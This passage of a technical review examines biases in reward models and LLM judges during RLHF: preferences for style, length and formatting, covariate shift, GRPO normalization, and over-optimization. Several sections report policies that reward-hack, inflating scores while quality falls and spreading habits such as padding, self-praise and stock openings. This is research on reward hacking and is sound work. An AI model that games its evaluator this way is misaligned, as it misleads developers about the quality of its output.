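They ran the same analysis on a second collection, Community Alignment, in which one Llama model had written every response, so the reward models could not distinguish responses by author. Instead, the reward models memorized choices by users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this, and they suspect that the reward models had learned an artifact of how the data was collected.

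### How much of a score depends on model style

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly finished reward models respond to the style of particular language models. They tested the DeBERTa model and four recent reward models, including one that led a major benchmark, on 4,800 responses by 24 language models to real users' requests.

They defined a model's style by the text to which the model assigns high probability. For each response, they divided the log of its probability under the model by its length in bytes. Some text is likely under every model, so they subtracted the median of this figure across the nine other models. A positive result means the response is more typical of this model than of the others. They calculated the rank correlation between this measure and the reward. The table shows the results for four of the ten language models.

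| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, built on Llama | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, built on Llama | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.23 | 0.16 |

The correlations for each reward model averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variance on average. Fein and colleagues give a range of 4% to 16% for individual language models, based on correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. But the largest correlation they report is 0.37, or about 14% of the variance, and only seven of the 50 are as large as 0.2.

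All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with Qwen3 8B's style, so the reward models did not simply favor the model they were built on. Some of these correlations may reflect differences in quality, which the analysis didn't adjust for. If responses typical of Qwen2.5 7B tend to be better, a perfect evaluator would show a positive correlation too.

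The two studies measured different things, which may be why one found an average of only 1% while the other found that model identity matters most in PRISM. The 1% figure is based on style, and a response can be typical of Qwen2.5 7B without coming from it. None of the ten language models that define the styles is from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the method needs access to a model's probabilities. Each correlation also covers only one style, while the PRISM analysis used the identities of all 21 models together.

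The studies also analyzed different outcomes. Fein and colleagues analyzed scores for responses to many different prompts, and much of the variation in those scores may come from the prompts and from large differences in quality. Verhoeven and colleagues analyzed which of two responses to the same prompt a reward model favors. A property can have the largest effect on that choice and still explain little of the overall variation in scores.

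A style effect that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores can also become important when responses are otherwise similar. Suppose the other differences between responses shrink to a fifth of their size while the style differences stay the same. The variance from everything else then falls by a factor of 25, from 99 times the variance from style to about 4 times, so style accounts for about 20% of the total.

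The reward models also differ. Those in the PRISM study were small and were trained for too long on one data set. The recent ones that Fein and colleagues tested are stronger, and their developers curated the training data.

### Length and formatting

Some differences between models' styles are easy to measure, and length is the best known. In the PRISM study, the reward models tended to favor the longer and more complex of two unseen responses, and had to memorize cases where users preferred a brief one, sometimes a single word. They also predicted that users would prefer an answer to a refusal, and had to memorize the exceptions.

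Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models can have the opposite problem. They had each reward model choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to school math questions. The correct answers averaged 171 words in one version and 477 in the other, while the incorrect answers averaged 184. The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct answer.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
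|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, built on Llama | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, built on Llama | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance until the correct answer was made longer, and then it usually picked that answer. The other four reward models did worse when the correct answer was longer, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length. Their lower accuracy may also partly reflect padding or mistakes that Llama 3.1 8B added when it expanded the short answers into long ones. On a general benchmark, all five reward models still tended to score longer responses higher.

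Formatting can matter even more. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) paired responses that had a certain kind of formatting with copies that lacked it. An evaluator that ignores formatting should choose each version about half the time. The table shows how often several evaluators chose the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

| Evaluator | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
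|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic (LLM judge) | 99% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 78% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

All five favored bold text, but they differed on emoji. The training data seems to explain some of this. In FsfairX's training data, the preferred responses contained bold text and lists more often than the rejected ones, but emoji less often, and FsfairX's choices followed the same pattern. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favored lists more than the original did.

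People also like some formatting. In nearly 50,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred responses and 4.5% of the rejected ones. This difference is modest, and it arises partly because better models use more formatting. A reward model that picks the bold version of identical text 96% of the time has learned a preference far stronger than the weak association in the human choices.

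A reward model can learn such a rule from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with lists from a training set, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the response with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7% of the data, it chose them 77.5% of the time.

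Language models differ in how much they use formatting. Zhang and colleagues note, for example, that Gemma models use more emoji than Llama and Mistral models. A reward model that responds to formatting will therefore favor some language models over others, even if it has learned nothing else about which model wrote the text.

Expressions of doubt could have a similar effect. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, reward models chose them over incorrect ones less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Earlier studies found that human writers express belief or doubt more often than language models do, so this penalty may lower the scores of human text.

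### Predictable wording

Reward models may also favor text that is easy to predict. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = e^(−(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_T) / T)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Machine text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a detector that used only predictability reached an AUROC of 85.5% on GPT-4's stories.

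Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. Some were ordinary changes of subject, such as programming to American history. Others were designed so that the right response was less typical of internet text. Their main reward model, built on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, picked the right response 66% of the time on average. It agreed slightly more often, 70% of the time, with a rule that always picks the response with lower perplexity.

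Clymer and colleagues doubt that perplexity itself was the shortcut feature. If it were, reward models should have relied on it more when it had worked well in their training data, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. They suggest that a reward model more readily learns features that were common in its original training text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, and that texts with these features happen to have low perplexity. They consider the evidence for this explanation weak. Under either explanation, a reward model could favor machine text for being predictable, without recognizing any particular model's style.

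### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

Text by a new language model may be unlike anything in a reward model's training data. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested how unfamiliar text affects the DeBERTa model that Lee and colleagues had used as a detector. The model had learned from comparisons of English summaries, so the researchers translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

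They recorded how often the reward model chose the summary people had preferred, and how confident it was. Its confidence is the probability the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to its choice. If it is 80% confident in each of 100 choices, about 80 of them should be right. The last column shows the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Original text | Summaries | Accuracy | Confidence error |
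|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the original text lowered it by only 2.0. The model apparently based its scores mostly on the summaries rather than on how they related to the original text.

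LeVine and colleagues also changed words at random, in varying amounts. When they changed only a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence also fell and matched the low accuracy. Translating the summaries had an effect similar to changing about 15% of the words.

Reward models seem to be most overconfident when responses are slightly unfamiliar. A new language model's responses are fluent and on topic, so they are probably closer to lightly altered text than to scrambled text. But translated or randomly altered text is a poor substitute for text written by a new model. Machine translation can introduce errors, and after heavy scrambling it's unclear whether the response people preferred is still the better one.

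The reward model in that experiment is much less accurate than the best current ones. Fein and colleagues measured its accuracy at 26.4% on RewardBench 2, where the evaluator usually has to pick the best of four responses, so it did about as well as guessing. The four newer reward models scored between 69.8% and 89.4%. We can therefore infer little about current reward models from the exact 2023 figures.

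More recent work gives some support to the general pattern. The LitBench reward model, which was trained on human stories, did much better on them than on several collections that included machine text. In PRISM, the reward models relied more on simple cues such as length on pairs they had not seen before.

Recent evidence on confidence is more limited. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A good evaluator should favor the "high" label more often on questions it can answer correctly itself. The correlation between favoring "high" and answering correctly was 0.35 for the best reward model and close to zero for DeBERTa. This measures how reward models respond to stated confidence, not how accurate their own probabilities are.

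The PRISM data could provide a better test. Verhoeven and colleagues held out users, so their reward models were trained on responses by every language model in the test data. They recommend that benchmarks also hold out language models. Training on responses by 20 of the 21 models and testing on the last one would show how much accuracy and confidence decline on responses by a new model.

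## Reinforcement learning that scores only model text

During reinforcement learning, an evaluator scores text from only one language model, the one that developers are training (known as the policy). Each round of scores changes the policy slightly, so the evaluator is always scoring text from a slightly newer model. It usually doesn't compare this text with human writing, which makes some of its errors harmless and others more harmful.

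### The training loop

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of its responses. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and training repeats three steps:

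1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, often several to each prompt.
2. The reward model, or another evaluator, scores every response.
3. An update makes responses that scored well more likely and responses that scored badly less likely.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, for example, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step, so 200 steps produced about 100,000 responses. Text written by the current version of the policy is called on-policy text.

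A response scores well if it beats the other responses to the same prompt. Methods that sample a group of responses compute

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

and raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage. Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they move apart.

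Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use a simple rule, borrowed from evolutionary biology, to predict what a policy will learn:

change in a feature ≈ η × covariance of the feature with the reward

A feature is any measurable property of a response, such as its length. The covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt, and η depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The policy therefore produces more of any feature that correlates with high reward, whether or not that feature causes the reward.

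To test the rule, the researchers edited a small reward model to score headers, lists and other formatting higher or lower. They forecast the effect of each edit and then trained policies for 200 steps. The forecasts agreed across six starting policies for 20 changes, and they got the direction of all 20 right. They also explained 82% of the size of the changes. These figures exclude two of the eight edits, after which response length went out of control. A rival forecast that considered only how the reward model scored each kind of formatting explained only 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length.

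### Errors that cancel

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change a covariance. An offset shared by all of the policy's responses to a prompt therefore has no effect on training, even if the offset differs from prompt to prompt.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

group-normalized advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

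*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change this figure, so it also removes the effect of a perfectly even compression. The table shows four responses whose true qualities are 3, 4, 4 and 5.

| Evaluator | Rewards | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3, 4, 4, 5 | −1.22, 0, 0, +1.22 |
| Every score 0.6 too high | 3.6, 4.6, 4.6, 5.6 | −1.22, 0, 0, +1.22 |
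| Gaps half their true size | 3.5, 4, 4, 4.5 | −1.22, 0, 0, +1.22 |
| Last two responses reversed | 3, 4, 5, 4 | −1.22, 0, +1.22, 0 |
| Top score for everything | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The rank reversal does affect the policy, because the update makes the third response more likely instead of the best one. If all the responses in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. So the LLM judge that gave every machine story a 5 on six dimensions would be useless as a reward on those dimensions.

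Real compression is less harmless than the third row suggests, because noise can reverse the order of scores that are close together.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures compression inside the loop by the share of response pairs with tied rewards and the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. If a judge gives six of eight responses a 5 and the other two a 4, 16 of the 28 pairs (57%) are tied.

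Developers can prevent ties by forcing the judge to rank responses. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a policy that generated 16 responses per prompt. An LLM judge compared each response only with its neighbors in a ring, so that each appeared once first and once second. This took 16 comparisons instead of 120, and no group could end in a complete tie. But a forced ranking also separates equally good responses, and the policy then trains on those arbitrary differences.

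An offset matters again when scores are compared with a fixed standard. If a developer keeps only responses that score at least 4.5 as training examples, one response in the table passes with accurate scores, but three pass when every score is 0.6 too high.

Human text in the group has a similar effect. Suppose a developer adds a human response of quality 5, equal to the best of the four machine responses. With accurate scores, the group average is 4.2 and the human response has an advantage of +0.8 before normalization. If the evaluator scores all machine text two points too high, the average becomes 5.8 and the human response's advantage becomes −0.8. Training would then push the policy away from one of the two best responses.

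### Full-sized updates from small differences

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a problem when the responses in a group are about equally good. Suppose the reward is the sum of quality and a style feature unrelated to quality, and style has a standard deviation of 0.3 among the responses. The table compares a group whose quality varies widely with one whose quality hardly varies. The last four rows show the covariance of quality or style with the advantage. Under the rule above, the change in the policy is proportional to this covariance.

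| | Quality SD 1 | Quality SD 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reward variance from quality | 92% | 10% |
| Push toward quality, not normalized | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Push toward style, not normalized | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Push toward quality, normalized | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Push toward style, normalized | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Quality accounts for 1² / (1² + 0.3²) = 92% of the reward variance in the first group and 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 10% in the second. The evaluator is equally good in both groups, so the drop is range restriction again. Without normalization, the second group would cause a smaller update because its rewards are closer together. Normalization restores the update to full size, which triples the push toward style.

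The same thing happens with random noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total however close the rewards are, unless all the rewards are tied. With two responses, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), so a small difference counts as much as a large one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the variance of the random error in GRPO's updates. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples it.

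Not every method normalizes in this way. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average but skips the division, and Baldo and colleagues did the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when training used a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference when the reward reliably checked whether answers were right. Both results fit the calculation, though the quality scores came from benchmarks that use LLM judges.

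Skipping the division doesn't correct the evaluator. In the second group of the example, the push toward style is still nine times the push toward quality, so the policy still learns to favor style, only more slowly.

The standard deviations in the example are invented. Measuring the real ones would require several human grades for each of many responses to the same prompt, repeated during training. Quality plausibly varies less as a policy improves and its bad responses disappear, but the studies above don't measure this.

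### Why more of the original data wouldn't help

The reward model learns from the starting model's responses, but every update moves the policy further from that model. Ackermann and colleagues analyze this problem as covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. People would still judge any given response as they did before, but the policy now produces a different mix of responses.

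Covariate shift causes lasting problems if the reward model is also misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights reproduces human judgment exactly. The best setting is then a compromise that depends on which responses the reward model scores.

Suppose readers' ratings rise with an answer's length up to 400 words and fall after that, but a simple reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The starting model's answers have between 100 and 300 words, so the best line slopes upward. Reinforcement learning then pushes answers past 400 words, where the score keeps rising while quality falls. Training the reward model on a million more answers of 100 to 300 words would estimate the slope more precisely, but the line would still slope upward.

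In the general version of the argument, θ° is the setting that best fits human choices between the starting model's responses, and θ* is the one that best fits choices between the current policy's responses. By definition,

loss of θ° on current responses ≥ loss of θ* on current responses

and the two are typically equal only at the first step. More data from the starting model brings the reward model closer to θ°, when training now needs θ*. Even unlimited data and unlimited training may therefore fail to produce the best policy.

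Even a flexible reward model has to extrapolate to text that the starting model rarely produces, because a few hundred thousand pairs contain almost none of it. In theory, a perfectly flexible reward model with unlimited data from the starting model would avoid this problem. Language models give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the data would eventually include examples of everything.

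The prompts can shift as well as the responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats these two shifts separately, since developers often train the policy on different prompts from those in the preference data. A reward model can therefore be scoring responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompts even before the policy's first update.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it can be weak. In theory, training with the penalty produces a policy that multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), up to a constant for each prompt. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.005. At that value, if two responses are equally good, an error of 0.01 in one's score would multiply its probability relative to the other by e², or about 7.4. Training does not get that far. When the researchers varied β, the effect of a changed reward on the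 policy leveled off at about half of what the theory implies.

### Accuracy on later responses

Few experiments directly measure a reward model's accuracy on a policy's later responses. Doing so requires new quality judgments at several points in training.

Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy in a toy problem where each "response" is a point on a plane. Their reward model was a neural network with four hidden units, and they checked how often it correctly ranked two points from the current policy. It was accurate at the start but quickly got worse as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. This shows that the mechanism can work as they describe, but a network this small is far more misspecified than a modern reward model.

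For their experiments with language models, they report how good the policies became, but not how accurate the reward models remained. On a summarization task, refitting the reward model with extra weight on pairs typical of the current policy raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%. That supports their account, but a simpler change achieved much of the gain. Keeping the original reward model and measuring the KL penalty from a recent version of the policy, instead of from the starting model, raised the win rate to 67.5%. The original reward model evidently still gave useful scores on text somewhat different from its training data. Each figure comes from a single run.

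Older evidence compares accuracy across data sets. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a collection of machine responses with preferences by GPT-4. It agreed with 77.5% of the choices in held-out UltraFeedback pairs and with an average of 65.6% in five other collections. But some collections are harder than others for any reward model, as a comparison with reward models trained on the test collection itself shows:

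| Test collection | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on the test collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74.4% | 74.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.0% | 70.4% |

The UltraFeedback model lost nothing on Chatbot Arena, where people compare responses by many models, but it lost 12 points on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an early Anthropic assistant. The prompts, the responding models and the judges all differ between collections, so we can't attribute the loss to new responses alone. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cleaner design that tests reward models on new prompts, on responses by new models, and on both together.

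*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured a reward throughout training and found no such decline. An LLM judge gave each response a probability of being correct, which the researchers checked against an answer key for all 25,600 responses in a run. The judge's average calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary way of getting probabilities from the same model. The gap between reward and true accuracy stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's accuracy.

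An evaluator can therefore stay accurate while the policy changes, at least when each answer is either right or wrong. The run was fairly short, with a quarter as many responses as Baldo and colleagues' experiments. Style can also affect the score more when the evaluator judges stories or advice, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Rising scores, falling quality

Training too long on an imperfect reward can make a policy worse while its scores keep improving, a problem called over-optimization. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the proxies.

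*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates their result. The gold reward at first rises roughly with √K, where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, so quadrupling the divergence roughly doubles the gain. Beyond some point, the gold reward falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. The 2023 law doesn't cover how that point depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, which is the question the newer paper addresses.

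Baldo and colleagues recently tested this on a much stronger policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. One of their reward models came from LitBench and was trained on votes on human-written stories. The policy's score on that reward model rose throughout training, but its score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and had dropped to 54.8 by step 200.

LitBench's reward model was likely to fail this way because it already ranked machine stories poorly, and the policy's text was unlike its training data from the first step. The experiment can't show how much of the decline comes from that initial mismatch and how much from drift during training.

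The second reward model in the study was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between counseling replies. Its scores also kept rising while the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The policy's communication style worsened more than its clinical accuracy. Late in training, clinical accuracy was 3.54, compared with 3.66 at the peak, while the rating for avoiding problems typical of AI communication had fallen from 3.29 to 2.52.

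LLM judges can fail in the same way as reward models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with ordinary judges got rising scores from the training judge but falling scores from a stronger, gold-standard judge. Policies trained with judges that reason before scoring did well with the gold-standard judge, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that many of these high scores were undeserved. A gold-standard judge can share the training judge's weaknesses, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

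The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with reward models that write out their reasoning. They beat simpler reward models on held-out comparisons, but the advantage shrinks during policy training and often reverses. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses therefore does not reliably predict which evaluator will train the better policy.

In nearly all of these experiments, another model, the gold evaluator, measures "true quality", and it may be wrong about whether or when quality fell. Still, a growing gap between the two evaluators means that at least one is becoming less accurate on the policy's text, probably the one the policy is optimizing. Human readers can confirm some of the damage because the repeated patterns in the policies' text become easy to see.

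### Habits that spread through a policy's writing

In the counseling experiment, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the story experiment, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither word is a flaw in a single response, and a reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect repetition across responses.

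Even a small reward for such a habit is enough to make it common, because the effect compounds. If an opening earns a steady bonus, each training step multiplies the odds of using it by about the same factor. Suppose 1% of replies use the opening at first and each step raises the odds by 2.5%. After 100 steps, about 11% of replies use it, and after 200 steps, about 59% do. The habit would be hard to spot for the first third of the run.

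Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for such patterns in the counseling replies, and it listed 20. An LLM also counted how often they appeared. By the end of training on the reward model alone, over 90% of replies showed at least one pattern. The average was more than four per reply, nearly three times the average at the start. For stories, the list included inflated length and overlong sentimental epilogues. Some patterns also appeared in the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

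*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports similar patterns in a policy trained to write very long texts: stock openings such as "Early morning...", lightly reworded repetitions and a tendency to use sophisticated-sounding words. The paper traces all three to the training rewards but does not report how common they were.

Better measurements exist for formatting. After 600 steps of training in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a typical response contained about 16.5 headers and bold phrases and 15.5 list markers, and 39% of responses closed with a summary. The researchers deleted these elements from 18,537 responses and scored the remaining text again. Removing headers and bold lowered the reward by 0.17 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03. Removing both lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. A test that removes one kind of formatting at a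 time would therefore understate how much this reward model depends on formatting.

This reward model also scored the policies about 0.7 standard deviations higher than two stronger reward models did. Formatting and length probably each explain part of that gap.

Responses often grow longer during training, though some of the added length may be useful. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared a writing policy trained with a conventional reward model to one trained with a reward based on comparisons. The first policy's average response was 45% longer, and 22% of it was redundant explanation or self-praise added to the piece. That share was 4% for the second policy and 10% for the model it started from. In *R2-Write* (2026), responses grew longer in ordinary reinforcement learning but shorter when the researchers also rewarded the writing process.

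Shorter responses can also be better. Hong and colleagues trained a policy with a reward model designed to avoid extreme scores. Compared with an ordinary reward model, it made the responses 40% shorter and raised the win rate on a chat benchmark scored by an LLM judge by 7%. By this measure, much of the extra length under the ordinary reward model apparently added nothing.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's writing more or less repetitive. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a repetition score for a small model's stories rose from 11.5 to 13.6 when the reward came from an LLM scoring them against written criteria. It fell to 7.5 with the paper's own method, which compares stories in pairs.

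Evaluators don't cause every change in style. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined models trained on math problems with a program that checks the answers. The internal features that grew along with the reward mostly represented paragraph breaks, new lines and Markdown. Accuracy rose far more under a strict rule about answer format than under a lenient one. The program was designed to reward correct formatting, so the models learned it as intended.

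Style can also drift because it isn't scored. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes models whose reasoning becomes ungrammatical or even illegible when only the final answer earns a reward. Even an evaluator that judges prose poorly might keep text more readable than an answer checker does.

The style of finished commercial models is harder to connect to their rewards. Lambert lists heavy Markdown, line breaks and emoji as familiar traits of modern chat models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1's text, 9.1 in Claude Opus 4.6's and none in Llama's, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the companies behind these models also use different data and fine-tuning. The paper's most direct evidence is that Llama 3.1 8B used 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words before its final stages of training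 and none afterward. This shows that those stages can remove a habit, but not which stage removed it or why the other models use em dashes.

### Models grading models

Language models often both write the responses in reward data and choose which ones are preferred. Lin and colleagues list six preference collections with about 947,000 examples in total. Language models wrote nearly all of the responses, and GPT-4 chose the preferred ones in UltraFeedback and Nectar, which together make up 74% of the examples. The list is from 2024 and includes only the collections that one study selected.

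Newer recipes can work without any new human judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open model trained on prompts from HH-RLHF, with a Skywork reward model producing every reward. HH-RLHF also includes human choices between responses, but the developers used these only to analyze the data before training. They added a length penalty because the model's responses had grown longer in earlier stages of training without becoming correspondingly more useful.

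The experiments of Ackermann and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues use other Skywork models as the measure of true quality. If a developer trained a policy on one Skywork model and checked the result with another, a preference that both models share, such as the one Fein and colleagues found for text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, would look like an improvement.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on its own scores. The policy writes a group of responses, and the reward model learns to widen the gap between responses it already scores above its expected score for the prompt and those it scores below. No person or other model provides labels. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, so the method can strengthen distinctions the reward model already makes. But if the reward model consistently scores headers too high, responses with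 headers will land in the upper group, and nothing in the procedure would correct the error.

These loops save a lot of money and have produced better policies. The model for Indian languages that was trained against an LLM judge gained 13 points on a coding benchmark and 6 to 9 points on several knowledge tests, but got worse on some other tests. Its developers used the version from step 20 to limit drift, although the judge gave another version a higher score.

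Without human grades, developers can't tell a correct preference from an error that their models share. For instance, LLM judges strongly preferred GPT-4's product ads, and only human choices showed that people leaned the other way. If such judges supplied all the feedback, training would push a policy to write more ads like GPT-4's, and its scores might improve on every automatic check. This is an inference from the judges' behavior outside training. A direct test would train two policies that differ only in whether people or models made the preference choices, then have people grade both policies' outputs without knowing which is which.

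The absence of human text has a separate effect, which follows from the covariance rule. Training can change a feature only if the feature varies among the responses to a prompt. If 99% of a policy's stories contain "galactic", only about 15% of groups of 16 will include a story without it. Once every story contains the word, even a perfect human judge could not remove it by comparing the stories, because there would be no story without it to prefer. Adding a human-written story to the group would provide an alternative, but it would also reintroduce the problem of offsets, since the evaluator would have to score human and machine text on the same scale.

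## Keeping the evaluator accurate as the model changes

When a policy's text has drifted from the reward model's training data, developers can pay people to grade the new text, which is the only way to find out what people think of it. The cheaper options are to reweight the old grades, train the reward model on its own scores, correct known biases, or use a judge that outputs a confidence estimate.

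### New human grades on the policy's own text

The direct remedy for covariate shift is to refit the reward model to new human comparisons of the current policy's responses. In the earlier example of ratings that fall beyond 400 words, a straight line refitted to answers of 400 to 600 words would slope downward. The reward model would still be too simple to fit ratings at every length, but it would be accurate for the answers the policy now writes.

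*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated this cycle for several rounds, using a gold-standard reward model in place of human graders. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained. Restarting from the base policy in each round was the most robust choice, though it limited how far training could go.

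In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy continuously as new preference choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched conventional training on 200,000. The method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses that estimate to decide what to explore, so the fresh choices alone may not explain the tenfold reduction in data.

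Grades also become less informative as responses improve. If each rater picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, a majority of about 15 raters is right 95% of the time. If the responses are close enough that each rater is right only 55% of the time, the same accuracy takes about 270 raters. New grades also can't remove the raters' own biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

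Ackermann and colleagues avoid new grades by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's text. The importance weight of a comparison is

w = (π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)) / (π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected))

where π_now and π_start are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model would write a response. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts 1.5 times in the loss. The human choice drops out of the formula because people would choose the same way whichever model wrote the pair. With enough data, the refitted reward model approaches θ*, the best setting for the current policy's responses.

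The weights can become very large. If the current policy gives every token in two 500-token responses a probability 1% higher than before, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and a few such pairs would dominate the training. The researchers' error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the maximum weight is ten times larger, keeping the same bound takes about 100 times as many comparisons.

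To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. That turns 21,000 into 1.01, and a weight has to be as small as 10^−100 to fall to 0.79. Most comparisons therefore counted almost equally. The results were still good, as measured by win rates against reference responses, with another reward model as the judge:

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | With reweighting |
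|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

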